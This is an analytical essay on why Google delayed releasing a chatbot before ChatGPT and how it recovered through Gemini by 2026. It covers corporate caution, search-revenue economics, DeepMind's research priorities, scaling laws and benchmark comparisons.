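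Managers had several reasons to be nervous. In 2016 Microsoft had withdrawn a chatbot called Tay after users coaxed it into supporting Hitler. In 2018 Google employees had protested against a contract to analyse drone footage for the American military, and Pichai responded with AI principles that included building and testing systems for safety. Then in late 2020 Timnit Gebru, a leading AI ethics researcher at Google, said the company had fired her in a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. Google denied firing her and criticised the paper. After that, any offensive answer from a Google chatbot would have looked like a risk the company had been warned about.

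LaMDA caused a stranger dispute in 2022, when an engineer named Blake Lemoine became convinced that it was sentient. He published some of his conversations with it, and the story was in the news by mid-June. Fortune headlines from that summer show that Google rejected his conclusion and had fired him by the end of July. Lemoine says Google had considered releasing a version of LaMDA at its May conference but decided against it after his views began causing controversy internally. He is the only named source for this claim and had been in a dispute with Google, so his account is weak evidence that the episode delayed a launch. But the episode would have shown managers that a chatbot could embarrass them even when its answers were harmless.

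Google also worried about the law and publishers. Some researchers left because fears of legal and reputational harm were keeping chatbots out of search. Websites that depend on visitors from Google could lose them if a chatbot summarised their pages, and the company already had long-running disputes with news publishers. Pichai told Hard Fork that this was one reason for being careful with Bard. Some website owners were indeed angry when Google previewed AI answers in search without links to sources in February 2023, according to Search Engine Land's *Why a Google search revolution never happened*.

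Sergey Brin, who co-founded Google and sits on Alphabet's board, is the most senior person to blame the company's caution. In December 2025 he told an audience at Stanford University that Google had "messed up" after publishing the Transformer paper. The company was "too scared to bring it to people because chatbots say dumb things", he said in Stanford eCorner's *Google Origins and AI Futures* (2025). He called OpenAI's decision to go ahead "a super smart insight".

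Brin was admitting a mistake by his own company, which makes his account more believable. But he was speaking three years after the event, and he had left his management role at Alphabet in 2019, before Google refused to release Meena. He also did not say exactly what people were scared of. A chatbot that says dumb things might harm its users, embarrass the company or make people trust Google's search results less, and losing that trust is a business concern as much as an ethical one.

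Another reason, according to Brin, was that Google had not invested enough in computing power for the Transformer. This explanation fits 2020 better than 2022. OpenAI's GPT-3, published a few months after Meena, was 67 times as large. By 2022, Google had closed that gap with LaMDA but still had not released a chatbot. DeepMind, then a separate laboratory, was also training its own large language models.

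Google's speed after ChatGPT is harder to explain by caution. There is no sign that LaMDA became much safer between November 2022 and February 2023. Bloomberg reported that Google instead lowered the scores that experimental AI products had to reach on some of its tests. Google told the Wall Street Journal that it wanted testers to have Bard, even if it was imperfect, because there was so much excitement about the technology.

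At a conference in October 2025, Pichai said ChatGPT's launch had excited him "because I knew the window had shifted", according to NDTV's *We Were Working On Chatbot Too*. Millions of people had kept using a chatbot that made things up, so Google could expect them to forgive its own chatbot's mistakes too. In the same interview, he said Google's chatbot still had many problems in 2022 and would probably have come out a few months later anyway. City AM's *Google boss Pichai admits OpenAI won the first round* reports that he also thought Google faced a greater "reputational risk" than OpenAI.

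This is reasonable, and it would explain the timing without invoking search revenue. But Pichai has an obvious interest in describing the delay as responsible. The $100 billion fall in February 2023 also suggests that investors, at least, had not become very forgiving.

### What a chatbot could do to search revenue

In 2023 Suleyman denied that Google had been cautious and said it had been protecting its existing income, according to *Google shared AI knowledge with the world until ChatGPT caught up*. Alphabet's revenue in 2022 was nearly $283 billion, most of it from search advertising. A chatbot that answers a question directly gives people less reason to look at a page of links and advertisements.

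An established firm has a weaker incentive to launch a product that displaces income it already has, which economists call the replacement effect. The idea goes back to Arrow's 1962 article, which showed that a monopolist gains less from an invention than a newcomer would, because part of the monopolist's new profit only replaces its old profit.

A small model shows how this could lead a start-up to launch a chatbot while Google waits. A company's gain from each chatbot answer is:

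$$\text{gain} = a - c - d \times r$$

Here *a* is what the company earns from the answer, *c* is what the answer costs to produce, *r* is the revenue from one search, and *d* is the share of answers that replace one of the company's searches. A start-up has no search engine, so its *d* is zero.

Real figures give a rough value for *r*. At the Stanford event, the university's president said Google handles 10 million searches a minute, or about 5.3 trillion a year. Google's search revenue in 2025 was about $225 billion, so an average search brings in about 4 cents. The other numbers here are invented. Suppose an answer earns 2 cents and costs 1 cent, and half of all answers replace a Google search. For every 100 answers, the results are:

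| | Start-up | Google, with no rival chatbot | Google, after a rival launches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income from answers | $2.00 | $2.00 | $2.00 |
| Cost of answers | −$1.00 | −$1.00 | −$1.00 |
| Search revenue lost by launching | $0 | −$2.00 | −$0.40 |
| Gain | $1.00 | −$1.00 | $0.60 |

The start-up would make a dollar, so it launches. Google would make the same dollar on the same product, but it would also lose 50 searches worth 4 cents each, or $2 in total. That would leave it a dollar worse off, so it waits. With these numbers, Google would launch only if fewer than a quarter of the answers replaced a search.

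The last column shows the case where a rival has already launched a chatbot. Suppose 40 of those 50 searches would go to the rival's chatbot whatever Google did. If Google launches its own, it gives up only the other 10 and comes out ahead. The replacement effect therefore predicts that an established company will wait until it has a serious rival, then move quickly.

Google kept a chatbot to itself for almost three years and announced one 68 days after ChatGPT appeared. Suleyman said that companies like Google start "waking up" only when they face a real external threat. He also recalled that about half of the people at Google were sceptical of LaMDA, and that their objections included safety, false answers and harm to the search business. The Wall Street Journal's sources said that executives were worried about both Google's reputation and its search advertising.

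Suleyman is not a neutral witness. He had wanted to release LaMDA and could not, and he left in 2022 to co-found Inflection AI, which launched a rival chatbot the same week he made the comment about revenue. He later became head of AI at Microsoft. Nobody has published a document from before ChatGPT in which a Google executive refuses to release a chatbot because of advertising, whereas the safety objections are on record from 2020. But Google was under investigation for its power in search, so it would have had good reason not to put that motive in writing.

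The way Google presented Bard could support either explanation. Google kept it separate from the search engine and put a button under the chat box that sent the user to ordinary search results. *Google's head of ChatGPT rival Bard reassures employees* (Mollman, 2023) reported that the head of Bard told employees in March 2023 that it was "not search". Keeping them separate would have protected both search advertising and people's trust in search, which Bard's mistakes could have damaged.

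One weakness of the model is that it uses an average of 4 cents per search, although searches vary widely in value. A search for car insurance may be worth several dollars to advertisers, while a request for help with a poem is worth almost nothing. Early chatbot users often asked for poems and computer code. If the searches they gave up were worth only half a cent each, Google would have lost 25 cents per 100 answers instead of $2 and would have gained by launching first.

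The replacement effect also applies only if Google did not expect anyone else to launch a chatbot. A company that expects a rival has a strong reason to launch first, because it will lose the searches either way and is better off losing them to its own product. Pichai did not mention OpenAI among Google's competitors in September 2022, which is consistent with Google not expecting a rival. But he told Hard Fork that Google had followed OpenAI's models and knew how good its researchers were.

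Cost may have mattered more than it does in the model. At 1 cent each, AI answers to all of Google's 5.3 trillion annual searches would have cost about $53 billion, almost a third of its search revenue in 2022. The Decoder's *Google Bard gets logic update and more capable language models* notes that small models are cheaper to run, which gave Google another reason to use one for Bard. OpenAI earned nothing from ChatGPT at first, so the 2 cents in the table has to stand for income it hoped to make later, and investors had to cover the cost until then.

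Finally, the model leaves out the damage from bad answers. If each answer cost Google an average of 1.5 cents in lost trust, Google would lose money on every answer even if it lost no searches. Either lost trust or lost searches would therefore be enough reason for Google to wait, and no one can tell from the delay alone which explanation was right.

### AI answers in search

In May 2024 Google began showing AI Overviews, short answers written by a language model, above the usual links for many searches in the United States. This was a partial test of whether AI answers destroy search revenue, since the damage should have shown up soon afterwards.

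Alphabet's search revenue rose from $162 billion in 2022 to $175 billion in 2023, $198 billion in 2024 and about $225 billion in 2025. Pichai gave AI some of the credit, Quartz reported, saying that Google's leadership in AI, including AI Overviews, had driven its results in the last quarter of 2024.

These figures count against the idea that chatbots were about to ruin Google, but they are weaker evidence about why it waited. Search revenue might have grown for other reasons, such as higher advertising prices, and it might have grown faster without AI answers. Executives in 2021 could not have known how revenue would grow, so they might have held back out of fear for the search business, even if that fear was mistaken.

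Google also avoided the problem by putting the answers on a page where it could still sell advertisements. In the model, this raises what Google earns from an answer. If an answer earns 4 cents, the same as a search, Google gains a dollar per 100 answers even when half of them replace a search and no rival exists. The threat to revenue came from a chatbot without advertisements, like the one Google had in 2021.

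The search team had started looking for this solution before ChatGPT. Elizabeth Reid, the vice president in charge of search, told the Wall Street Journal that Google had been holding internal demonstrations of search with AI-written answers since early 2022. The team saw the most promise in questions with no single right answer, for which ordinary links often work badly. Google probably wanted AI answers in search but was not in a hurry to release them, since a company that only wanted to protect its old product would have had little reason to do this work.

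Caution better explains why Google refused to release Meena and LaMDA, because the evidence for it dates from the time of the refusals and covers products that did not threaten search. The refusals ended suddenly, which competition explains better. The two explanations overlap, since Google's advertising income depends on people trusting its answers. The technology analyst Dexter Thillien told the Associated Press in early 2023 that a wrong answer is "not great for a search engine".

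### Whether waiting was reasonable

In Google's defence, almost nobody expected ChatGPT to be so popular, perhaps not even OpenAI. Pichai told Hard Fork that the response from users was a pleasant surprise, "maybe even for them". He was guessing about another company's expectations, but OpenAI's decision to launch ChatGPT as a "research preview" supports him, because companies don't usually launch a product that way if they expect it to change an industry.

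Even OpenAI did not foresee the demand, so Google's managers were not obviously foolish to miss it. They could see from tests that more than a quarter of LaMDA's factual replies lacked support. They also knew of Tay's failure and had no example of a general-purpose chatbot that people loved despite its errors. Pichai said Google had perhaps paid more attention to where the models went wrong, while users saw their potential.

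Google had also received mixed reports from outside testers, a group of professional authors who tried a writing assistant based on LaMDA. The novelist Robin Sloan told the Associated Press that it was impressive at first but kept disappointing him in small ways and was of little use in his work. Some of the others liked it for research, as a faster and more decisive search engine. Sloan thought no better of ChatGPT as a literary assistant, so Google could not have learned from a test with novelists how many other people wanted a chatbot.

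Launching too early had also hurt Google. In the same Stanford talk, Brin said he had tried to sell Google Glass, a pair of computerised spectacles, before it was cheap or polished enough. He advised the students to develop an idea fully before announcing it, because expectations and costs build up afterwards. That advice would have been a reason not to release LaMDA in 2021.

But Google had options between a full launch and no launch. The Meena team had asked only for a limited release. Google could have run a trial labelled as an experiment, with a cap on users, as it did with Bard in 2023. This could still have produced an embarrassing headline, but it would also have shown whether people came back, which none of Google's tests measured. Pichai told Hard Fork that user feedback was important for improving a model. OpenAI began collecting that feedback from millions of people in December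 2022, when LaMDA was still available only to Google's employees and a small number of invited testers.

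## How DeepMind and Google Brain set their priorities

Like Google's managers, DeepMind and Google Brain could have delayed a chatbot, because they chose their own research problems, divided up their own computing power and decided what to publish. If DeepMind neglected language models because it preferred science, AlphaFold may be part of the reason Google fell behind.

### Games before language

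Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* (2026) gives the fullest account of DeepMind's research agenda. Mallaby interviewed Hassabis for more than thirty hours and also drew on critics and rivals, including Suleyman and Ilya Sutskever, long OpenAI's leading scientist. *The Infinity Man*, a mostly admiring review, suggests that Mallaby may have become a little too close to his subject.

DeepMind first became known for its work on games, which Hassabis described to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) as "the perfect proving ground for testing out algorithmic ideas". The laboratory specialised in reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and learns to favour the ones that earn a reward. Games suit this method because the result of each game supplies the reward. DeepMind's AlphaZero started with only the rules. Hassabis told Abram that it played 100,000 games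 against itself, then DeepMind trained a new version on the results and repeated the process. At chess and Go, it went from making random moves to playing better than the world champion in 16 or 17 rounds of training.

A conversation has no winner, so it is much harder to reward a program for talking well. In the same interview, from April 2026, Hassabis said that he and his colleagues had expected to need one to three more breakthroughs before a program could handle language and abstract concepts. He said that language was "a lot easier than we were all expecting", and that the Transformer and some reinforcement learning turned out to be enough.

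OpenAI bet that larger Transformers, trained on more text, would keep improving. Hassabis and his colleagues disparaged this work as "all brute force and no intelligence", according to a passage from Mallaby quoted in *Book review*, a post on the online forum LessWrong. The reviewer thinks that around 2019 DeepMind underestimated scaling laws, the formulas that predict how much a model will improve with more parameters, data and computing power, and that it fell behind for a while as a result.

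DeepMind probably did misjudge language, since Hassabis was admitting a mistake and his account agrees with Mallaby's. But it had mostly stopped doing so by late 2020, when it had a language model larger than GPT-3.

### Gopher, Chinchilla and Sparrow

*Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021) describes DeepMind's Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion. The paper came out in December 2021, but its fact sheet dates the model to December 2020, about seven months after OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 and weeks after the contest that AlphaFold 2 won.

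DeepMind's language model Gopher beat the best earlier models on about 81% of the tests that allowed a comparison. Larger models did much better at reading comprehension and fact-checking, but size helped less with logic and mathematics. DeepMind built Gopher for its own researchers, and the model's fact sheet states, "We will not make this model available publicly."

DeepMind then studied whether developers were spending their computing power well. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text. One of their three methods fitted this formula to the results:

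$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

*L* is the model's error in predicting text, *N* is its number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens it learns from. *E* is the error even a perfect model would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the extra error from too few parameters, and the third is the extra error from too little training. *A*, *B*, α and β are constants that the researchers estimated from the data.

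Training a language model takes about 6 × *N* × *D* operations, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens, so with fixed computing power a larger model has to learn from less text. Researchers had previously recommended using most of any additional computing power to make the model larger. With ten times the computing power, they suggested a model 5.5 times as large and only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow by about the same factor, roughly 3.2 times each.

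The best ratio is about 20 tokens per parameter, a rule of thumb given in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). At that ratio, training takes 6 × *N* × 20*N*, or 120*N*², operations. Hoffmann and colleagues put Gopher's budget at 5.76 × 10²³ operations, so the ideal size was:

$$N = \sqrt{\frac{5.76 \times 10^{23}}{120}} \approx 69 \text{ billion parameters}$$

DeepMind tested the prediction by building Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens of text. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher, GPT-3 and a model with 530 billion parameters on a wide range of tests. It was also a quarter of Gopher's size, so it needed roughly a quarter of the computation to produce each word, which was very useful for a company hoping to serve millions of people.

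In September 2022, about ten weeks before ChatGPT, DeepMind described a chatbot called Sparrow. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, built it from Chinchilla in four steps:

- They gave Chinchilla a hand-written example of a good conversation to imitate.
- They showed people several possible replies and asked which was best.
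- They gave people one of 23 rules, such as a ban on threats or on financial advice, and asked them to trick the chatbot into breaking it.
- They trained separate models to predict these judgements, then used reinforcement learning to make Sparrow's replies score well.

This is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the same general method that OpenAI used for ChatGPT. Sparrow could also search Google and show people the evidence it found. When it gave evidence for a factual answer, the evidence supported the answer 78% of the time. People who tried to make it break a rule succeeded in 8% of conversations. Glaese and colleagues wrote that the rules needed much more work before being used in a real product.

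Hassabis told Abram that DeepMind and the other leading laboratories had "fairly equivalent systems at the time" of ChatGPT's launch. Sparrow makes this plausible for answering factual questions but less certain for other uses. Glaese and colleagues designed Sparrow to find information, while many early ChatGPT users wanted help with code or creative writing. Only 3% of Gopher's training text came from the code-sharing site GitHub. Nobody has published a direct comparison of Sparrow and ChatGPT.

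DeepMind's early preference for games and science may therefore have delayed it by some months in 2019 and 2020, but does not explain why the public had no DeepMind chatbot in November 2022. Hassabis's explanation is that people who build a system are so aware of its flaws that they don't see how useful others would find it.

### Two laboratories with one owner

By autumn 2022 Google owned two advanced chatbots, LaMDA and Sparrow, but neither was available to the general public. Google Brain and DeepMind each hired their own researchers and had their own allocation of chips. According to *Book Review*, a post on the blog Millicosm, Mallaby blames much of Google's trouble with language models on its organisation, including internal power struggles and an aversion to risk.

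The two laboratories' language models give some support to this view. Glaese and colleagues note that the LaMDA team did not use reinforcement learning, so Google's best-known chatbot lacked a technique that another part of the company was using. The teams also used different software, JAX and Haiku for DeepMind's Gopher and Lingvo for LaMDA, so moving a method between them could mean rewriting its code.

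The timing of Chinchilla suggests a more expensive failure. In April 2022, a week after DeepMind published the Chinchilla paper, other Google researchers announced PaLM, a much larger language model:

| Model | Developer | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3.2 × 10²³ |
| Gopher | DeepMind | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 5.0 × 10²³ |
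| Chinchilla | DeepMind | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 5.9 × 10²³ |
| PaLM | Google, outside DeepMind | 540 billion | 780 billion | 1.4 | 25 × 10²³ |

The last column assumes six operations per parameter per token. By DeepMind's formula, the computing power used for PaLM would have suited a model of about 145 billion parameters trained on 2.9 trillion tokens. Google had used four times as much computing power as Chinchilla required to train a model that was far too large for its training data. The PaLM team may have learned of DeepMind's result too late to change course, though it is unclear when they learned of it. A single laboratory would have been more likely to find out in time.

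From the beginning, DeepMind had wanted to be separate from Google. When Hassabis sold the company in 2014, he negotiated for an outside committee to oversee the safe use of its technology. He invited Elon Musk to join it, and Musk hosted a committee meeting at SpaceX, then helped found OpenAI in 2015. The LessWrong *Book review* quotes Mallaby's account that Hassabis felt double-crossed because Musk had listened to DeepMind's plans and then started a rival.

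DeepMind's leaders later spent years negotiating for more independence from Google. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that they had sought a legal structure like a non-profit's, because they did not think a single company should control very powerful AI. Google had ended the talks the month before. During the talks, DeepMind had little reason to tie its work closely to Google's products. However, there is no public evidence that the talks delayed a particular chatbot, and they ended 19 months before ChatGPT came out.

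The laboratories were also less isolated than this history suggests. JAX came from Google Brain, and two of its creators, James Bradbury and Matthew Johnson, co-wrote the Gopher paper. DeepMind trained its models on Google's chips. The Millicosm reviewer argues that Google's organisation was not simply incompetent, since it produced the Transformer, the TPU and the widely used AI software TensorFlow.

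Rivalry between DeepMind and Google Brain probably wasted money and slowed the spread of good methods. But a single laboratory would still have needed permission to release a chatbot, and Google's managers had repeatedly refused permission for LaMDA.

### Computing power spread across many projects

Brin admitted that Google had invested too little computing power in the Transformer. This applies to Google Brain as much as to DeepMind, since Brain's Meena model was far smaller than GPT-3.

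David Luan, who worked at OpenAI and then at Google Brain, explained part of the difference between the two labs on the podcast Latent Space in 2024. Google Brain gave its researchers credits to spend on chips, so anyone who wanted to train one giant model had to persuade around 20 colleagues to put their own work aside. OpenAI instead put most of its resources behind a few large projects. Luan was not a neutral observer, because he had left Google to start a competing company.

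Credits of this kind work well for research when nobody knows which ideas will succeed, because they let many people try different ones. The Transformer, for example, came from a small group at Google. But the credits work poorly for scaling, because 20 small language models cannot do what one large model can.

By 2022, a shortage of computing power is a weaker explanation. Training LaMDA, Gopher, Chinchilla and PaLM took almost 4 × 10²⁴ operations in total, more than 12 times as many as training GPT-3. Google had enough computing power for a strong chatbot but had divided it among four models.

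Meanwhile, OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022. Epoch AI estimates that the training used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is about five times the total for Google's four models. But ChatGPT launched on an older model, so OpenAI's concentration of computing power explains its lead with GPT-4 in 2023 better than its lead with ChatGPT in 2022.

### What rivals learned from Google's papers

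OpenAI released its first GPT model, which used the Transformer, in June 2018, a year after Google researchers published the architecture. Jeff Dean restricted publication of Google's research in 2023 with this kind of borrowing in mind.

Chinchilla is an even clearer example, because it was a breakthrough in language models themselves, and DeepMind published the method eight months before ChatGPT was released. Meta used a similar method for its LLaMA models in February 2023, training the largest one, with 65 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. DeepMind had trained more than 400 experimental models to develop the method, but competitors could read the paper and use the result without repeating those experiments.

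DeepMind also used research that OpenAI had published. Rae and colleagues based Gopher on OpenAI's published design for GPT-2, with two changes. Hoffmann and colleagues corrected OpenAI's earlier research on scaling, and Glaese and colleagues collected human judgements in a similar way to OpenAI. If every laboratory had kept its work secret from 2017, Google would have kept the Transformer to itself for longer, but DeepMind would have had less to build on.

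Open publication of the Transformer explains why a company as small as OpenAI could compete at all, but not why Google was late, since Google's engineers had it first.

Google's restrictions have since become more formal. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind was holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, and that researchers often had to convince several colleagues before they could publish. The papers that do appear also contain less detail. DeepMind's report on Gopher gave the model's size, the number of chips and the mix of training data, and included a section on mistakes to avoid. Google's December 2023 report on the first Gemini models omitted the larger models' sizes.

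These limits have probably made particular techniques slower to copy, but they have not given Google a lasting lead. In August 2026 the Millicosm *Book Review* listed eight rival developers whose models it considered better than Gemini 3.1 Pro, then Google's most powerful. Secrecy also does little to protect techniques when the people who know them leave, and by that month Google had lost Noam Shazeer, the co-leader of Gemini, to OpenAI (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*).

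The restrictions have a cost as well, because the freedom to publish was probably part of DeepMind's appeal to scientists.

### Whether AlphaFold was the distraction

The simplest version of the distraction claim is that AlphaFold used up people and computing power that DeepMind needed for language models. The numbers do not support it:

| | AlphaFold 2 | Gopher |
|---|---|---|
| Authors on the main paper | 34 | 80 |
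| TPU v3 chips used for training | 64 | 4,096 |
| Operations to train the final models | About 1.5 × 10²² | About 5.0 × 10²³ |

DeepMind used more than 30 times as much computation to train Gopher as to train the five final AlphaFold 2 models. Rae and colleagues counted 4.7 × 10²¹ operations just for testing Gopher, more than the estimated 3 × 10²¹ for one AlphaFold 2 training run. These totals leave out failed experiments, but AlphaFold's would have had to use an enormous amount of computation to make up the difference.

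The two teams were also mostly different people. Only three names appear on both papers: Hassabis, Koray Kavukcuoglu and Oriol Vinyals, all senior figures at DeepMind. DeepMind had roughly 1,000 people in 2020, so AlphaFold's 34 authors were about 3% of its staff. Author lists are a rough measure of effort, since they can include people who helped for a week. Also, 34 exceptional researchers might have achieved a lot with language models. But the Sparrow paper has 34 authors too, which suggests that DeepMind could staff a chatbot project on the same scale.

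AlphaFold could still have distracted DeepMind's leaders. The LessWrong *Book review* argues that Hassabis was trying both to be a great scientist and to steer the world through the arrival of powerful AI, and that the second job needs someone's full attention. AlphaFold's success may also have strengthened his belief that clever ideas mattered more than scale. Both suggestions are plausible but hard to test. Hassabis is an author of the Gopher and Sparrow papers, so he was not ignoring language models, although the head of a lab may be listed on a paper without having spent much time on it.

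The Millicosm *Book Review* argues more broadly that Hassabis kept DeepMind working on weather prediction, theorem-proving, video and other projects while rivals concentrated on language models, and that these bets had not paid off. The reviewer is mainly explaining why Google trailed in 2026, so his argument applies less to its slow start in 2022. He thinks it was reasonable for Hassabis to look for a successor to today's language models, but faults him for never persuading the rest of DeepMind and Google to work towards a single goal.

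### Hassabis's complaint about chatbots

Hassabis regrets that chatbots got in the way of science. He told the Guardian in 2025 that if he'd had his way, he would have left AI in the lab for longer, done more things like AlphaFold and "maybe cured cancer or something like that".

He told her that he had imagined the world's best scientists developing general AI together, much as physicists collaborate at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. They would try to understand each step before taking the next, even if this took an extra decade or two. Meanwhile, specialised systems like AlphaFold would deliver cures, energy sources and new materials. The launch of ChatGPT ended that plan, and five months later he told Mallaby, "This is wartime."

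Science at DeepMind suffered somewhat because Hassabis became responsible for Google's consumer AI and had less time for research. DeepMind still published AlphaFold 3 in 2024, and has since released AlphaGenome, which predicts whether a change to a single letter of DNA is likely to cause disease. In August 2026 Hassabis handed daily management of the laboratory to Kavukcuoglu and became its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Nolan reports that Hassabis planned to spend more time at Isomorphic Labs.

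A few more years in the laboratory probably would not have cured cancer. Drug development is slow, and Isomorphic has yet to begin a human trial even with billions of dollars and software well beyond AlphaFold 3. More specialised models might have produced important discoveries by now, but most of the benefits would not yet have reached patients.

Hassabis lists several advantages of the way things went. Progress has been faster, and the public can use systems only three to six months behind those in the laboratories. People are getting used to AI gradually, which he thinks is safer than a sudden shock. Millions of users also find faults that a company's own testers miss. He said he was a scientist first but also "a pragmatic engineer" who had to deal with the world as it is.

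Mallaby goes further and argues that Hassabis and his colleagues had no more control over the race than anyone else in it. *The Infinity Man* calls this explanation plausible, "if perhaps also conveniently" so for Hassabis, and the LessWrong reviewer is not convinced that a race was inevitable. Mallaby's own reporting gives some reason for doubt. He writes that OpenAI rushed ChatGPT out because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release a similar chatbot. But Anthropic had built one, so without the rumour Hassabis might have gained only a little more time.

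## How Google recovered after 2023

By late 2026 Google was again one of the three companies with the most capable AI models, and its Gemini app had more than a billion monthly users. But OpenAI still had more users, and for much of the year Google's best model was less capable than its rivals' best models. Most of the likely causes of this uneven recovery have little to do with AlphaFold.

### One laboratory instead of two

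On 20 April 2023, a month after Bard opened to the public, Google merged Google Brain into DeepMind. Hassabis became chief executive of the combined laboratory and Jeff Dean its chief scientist. This put Hassabis in charge of Google's largest models but not yet the products built on them, and the team behind the chatbot app didn't join the laboratory until October 2024. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who took over daily management in August 2026, runs model development, research, the Gemini app and the developer teams, according to Free Press Journal's *Alphabet's AI Leadership Overhaul* (2026).

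The merger let Google concentrate on one family of models, Gemini, after its separate teams had trained LaMDA, Gopher, Chinchilla and PaLM. *How Google Went From AI Joke to OpenAI’s Biggest Problem* (2026), a commentator's history of the recovery, calls the merger the most important decision and argues that none of the later successes would have been possible without it.

The merger of Google's AI laboratories probably explains only part of its recovery. The merger mostly removed a handicap, since each laboratory had already built a strong language model by itself. The merged laboratory also fell behind in 2026, so having one laboratory was not enough.

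AlphaFold may have helped Hassabis get the job, because it showed he could lead a large project to a clear success. But he had also run DeepMind for 13 years and overseen AlphaGo.

### From Gemini 1.0 to Gemini 3

Google announced the first Gemini models on 6 December 2023. It said the largest, Gemini Ultra, scored 90.0% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, compared with 86.4% for OpenAI's GPT-4.

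The comparison favored Gemini because the two models were tested differently. Google's technical report shows that Gemini worked through each question up to 32 times before settling on an answer, while GPT-4's 86.4% came from a simpler method with a single answer. When Google used the 32-attempt method for both models, GPT-4 scored 87.3%. With the single-answer method, Gemini scored 83.7%, below GPT-4's 86.4%. Gemini Ultra also reached the public in February 2024, almost 11 months after GPT-4.

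Google then damaged its credibility twice. Gemini's launch video seemed to show the model responding to live speech and video, but Google had made it with still images and written prompts. In February 2024 Gemini's image generator drew racially diverse Nazi soldiers, and Google stopped it from generating pictures of people.

Google's models improved faster than their reputation did. Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in 2024, could take in a million tokens at once, enough for several long books, compared with 128,000 for OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and 200,000 for Anthropic's Claude 3 models. In March 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro debuted in first place on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. After Gemini 3 Pro came out on 18 November 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly declared his own "code red".

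The table compares Google's best model with its rivals' at four dates. The scores up to 2025 come from the companies' own announcements.

| Date | Test | Google | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | General knowledge (MMLU) | Gemini Ultra: 90.0% | GPT-4: 87.3% | Claude 2: 78.5% |
| March 2025 | Science questions (GPQA Diamond) | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 84.0% | o3-mini: 79.7% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 78.2% |
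| March 2025 | Fixing software (SWE-bench Verified) | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 63.8% | o3-mini: 49.3% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 70.3% |
| November 2025 | Science questions (GPQA Diamond) | Gemini 3 Pro: 91.9% | GPT-5.1: 88.1% | Claude Opus 4.5: 87.0% |
| November 2025 | Fixing software (SWE-bench Verified) | Gemini 3 Pro: 76.2% | GPT-5.1: 76.3% | Claude Opus 4.5: 80.9% |
| September 2026 | Command-line tasks (Terminal Bench 4) | Gemini 4 Argon: 57% | GPT-6 Astra: 59% | Claude Sonnet 5.5: 64% |

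Google did best on questions with a known answer, but Anthropic stayed ahead on software. Anthropic's lead mattered commercially because businesses pay a great deal for programming help, and because a model that can write and run code can do many other jobs on a computer.

### The model that never came out

Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026 and then no new top model for more than seven months. Pichai had said in May that the next major release would come in June. *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* (Mills, 2026) reports that most people expected this to be Gemini 3.5 Pro, which Google never released.

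In the *Q2 2026 earnings call* on 22 July, Pichai (2026) told investors that Gemini 3.5 Pro was "currently in testing" and that Google had begun its most ambitious training run yet, for Gemini 4. According to The Decoder, he also conceded that Google needed a stronger base model to catch up. A base model is what the first and largest stage of training produces, before a company teaches the model to follow instructions or use tools. A weak base model limits how much later training can improve the result, which may be why Google moved on to Gemini 4.

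Mills reported that poor morale at Google DeepMind contributed to the delay. Nolan noted that Alphabet's shares fell by about 5% when Google announced its change of leadership in August.

Meanwhile, Google kept improving Flash, its line of smaller and cheaper models. On the Intelligence Index, which the testing company Artificial Analysis compiles from many tests, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 41, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, supposed to be the better model, scored only 30. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) also shows how weak Google had become at computer tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 4% on Terminal Bench 4, where a model has to complete jobs by typing commands.

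By April 2026, Google had four coding products: Jules, Antigravity, Gemini CLI and Gemini Code Assist. *How Google Went From AI Joke to OpenAI's Biggest Problem* lists their overlap as one of the company's remaining problems. By July, Antigravity had more than 2.4 million weekly users, but even a well-designed coding tool depends on the model it uses.

### How Gemini 4 was received

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026. Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon*, presented it as a model for coding, office work and defence against cyberattacks, the areas where Google most needed to improve. A small group of security teams got access first, and paying customers got it on 13 October.

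In independent tests, Argon scored 53 on the Intelligence Index, level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and Artificial Analysis said Google was back among the top three laboratories. 智东西's *谷歌反击！Gemini 4 Argon性能比肩Astra，成本仅60%* (2026) notes that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 still scored higher. Argon led on AutomationBench, a test of business tasks, with 78% to Sonnet's 71%.

Argon was also much less likely to make things up. Artificial Analysis asked models factual questions and allowed them to say they did not know. Its hallucination rate is the share of questions a model answers wrongly out of all those it fails to answer correctly. For 100 questions, the results work out roughly as follows:

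| | Right | Wrong | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 50 | 8 | 42 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63 | 19 | 18 |

Astra answered more questions correctly, but Argon gave fewer than half as many wrong answers. That is useful to Google because it puts AI answers at the top of its search results.

Bloomberg reported on launch day that some Google employees had found Argon's everyday performance worse than its test scores suggested, especially on certain programming tasks. Google told Bloomberg this was inaccurate. The sources were anonymous, but the complaint is plausible because developers can train a model to do well on familiar kinds of test.

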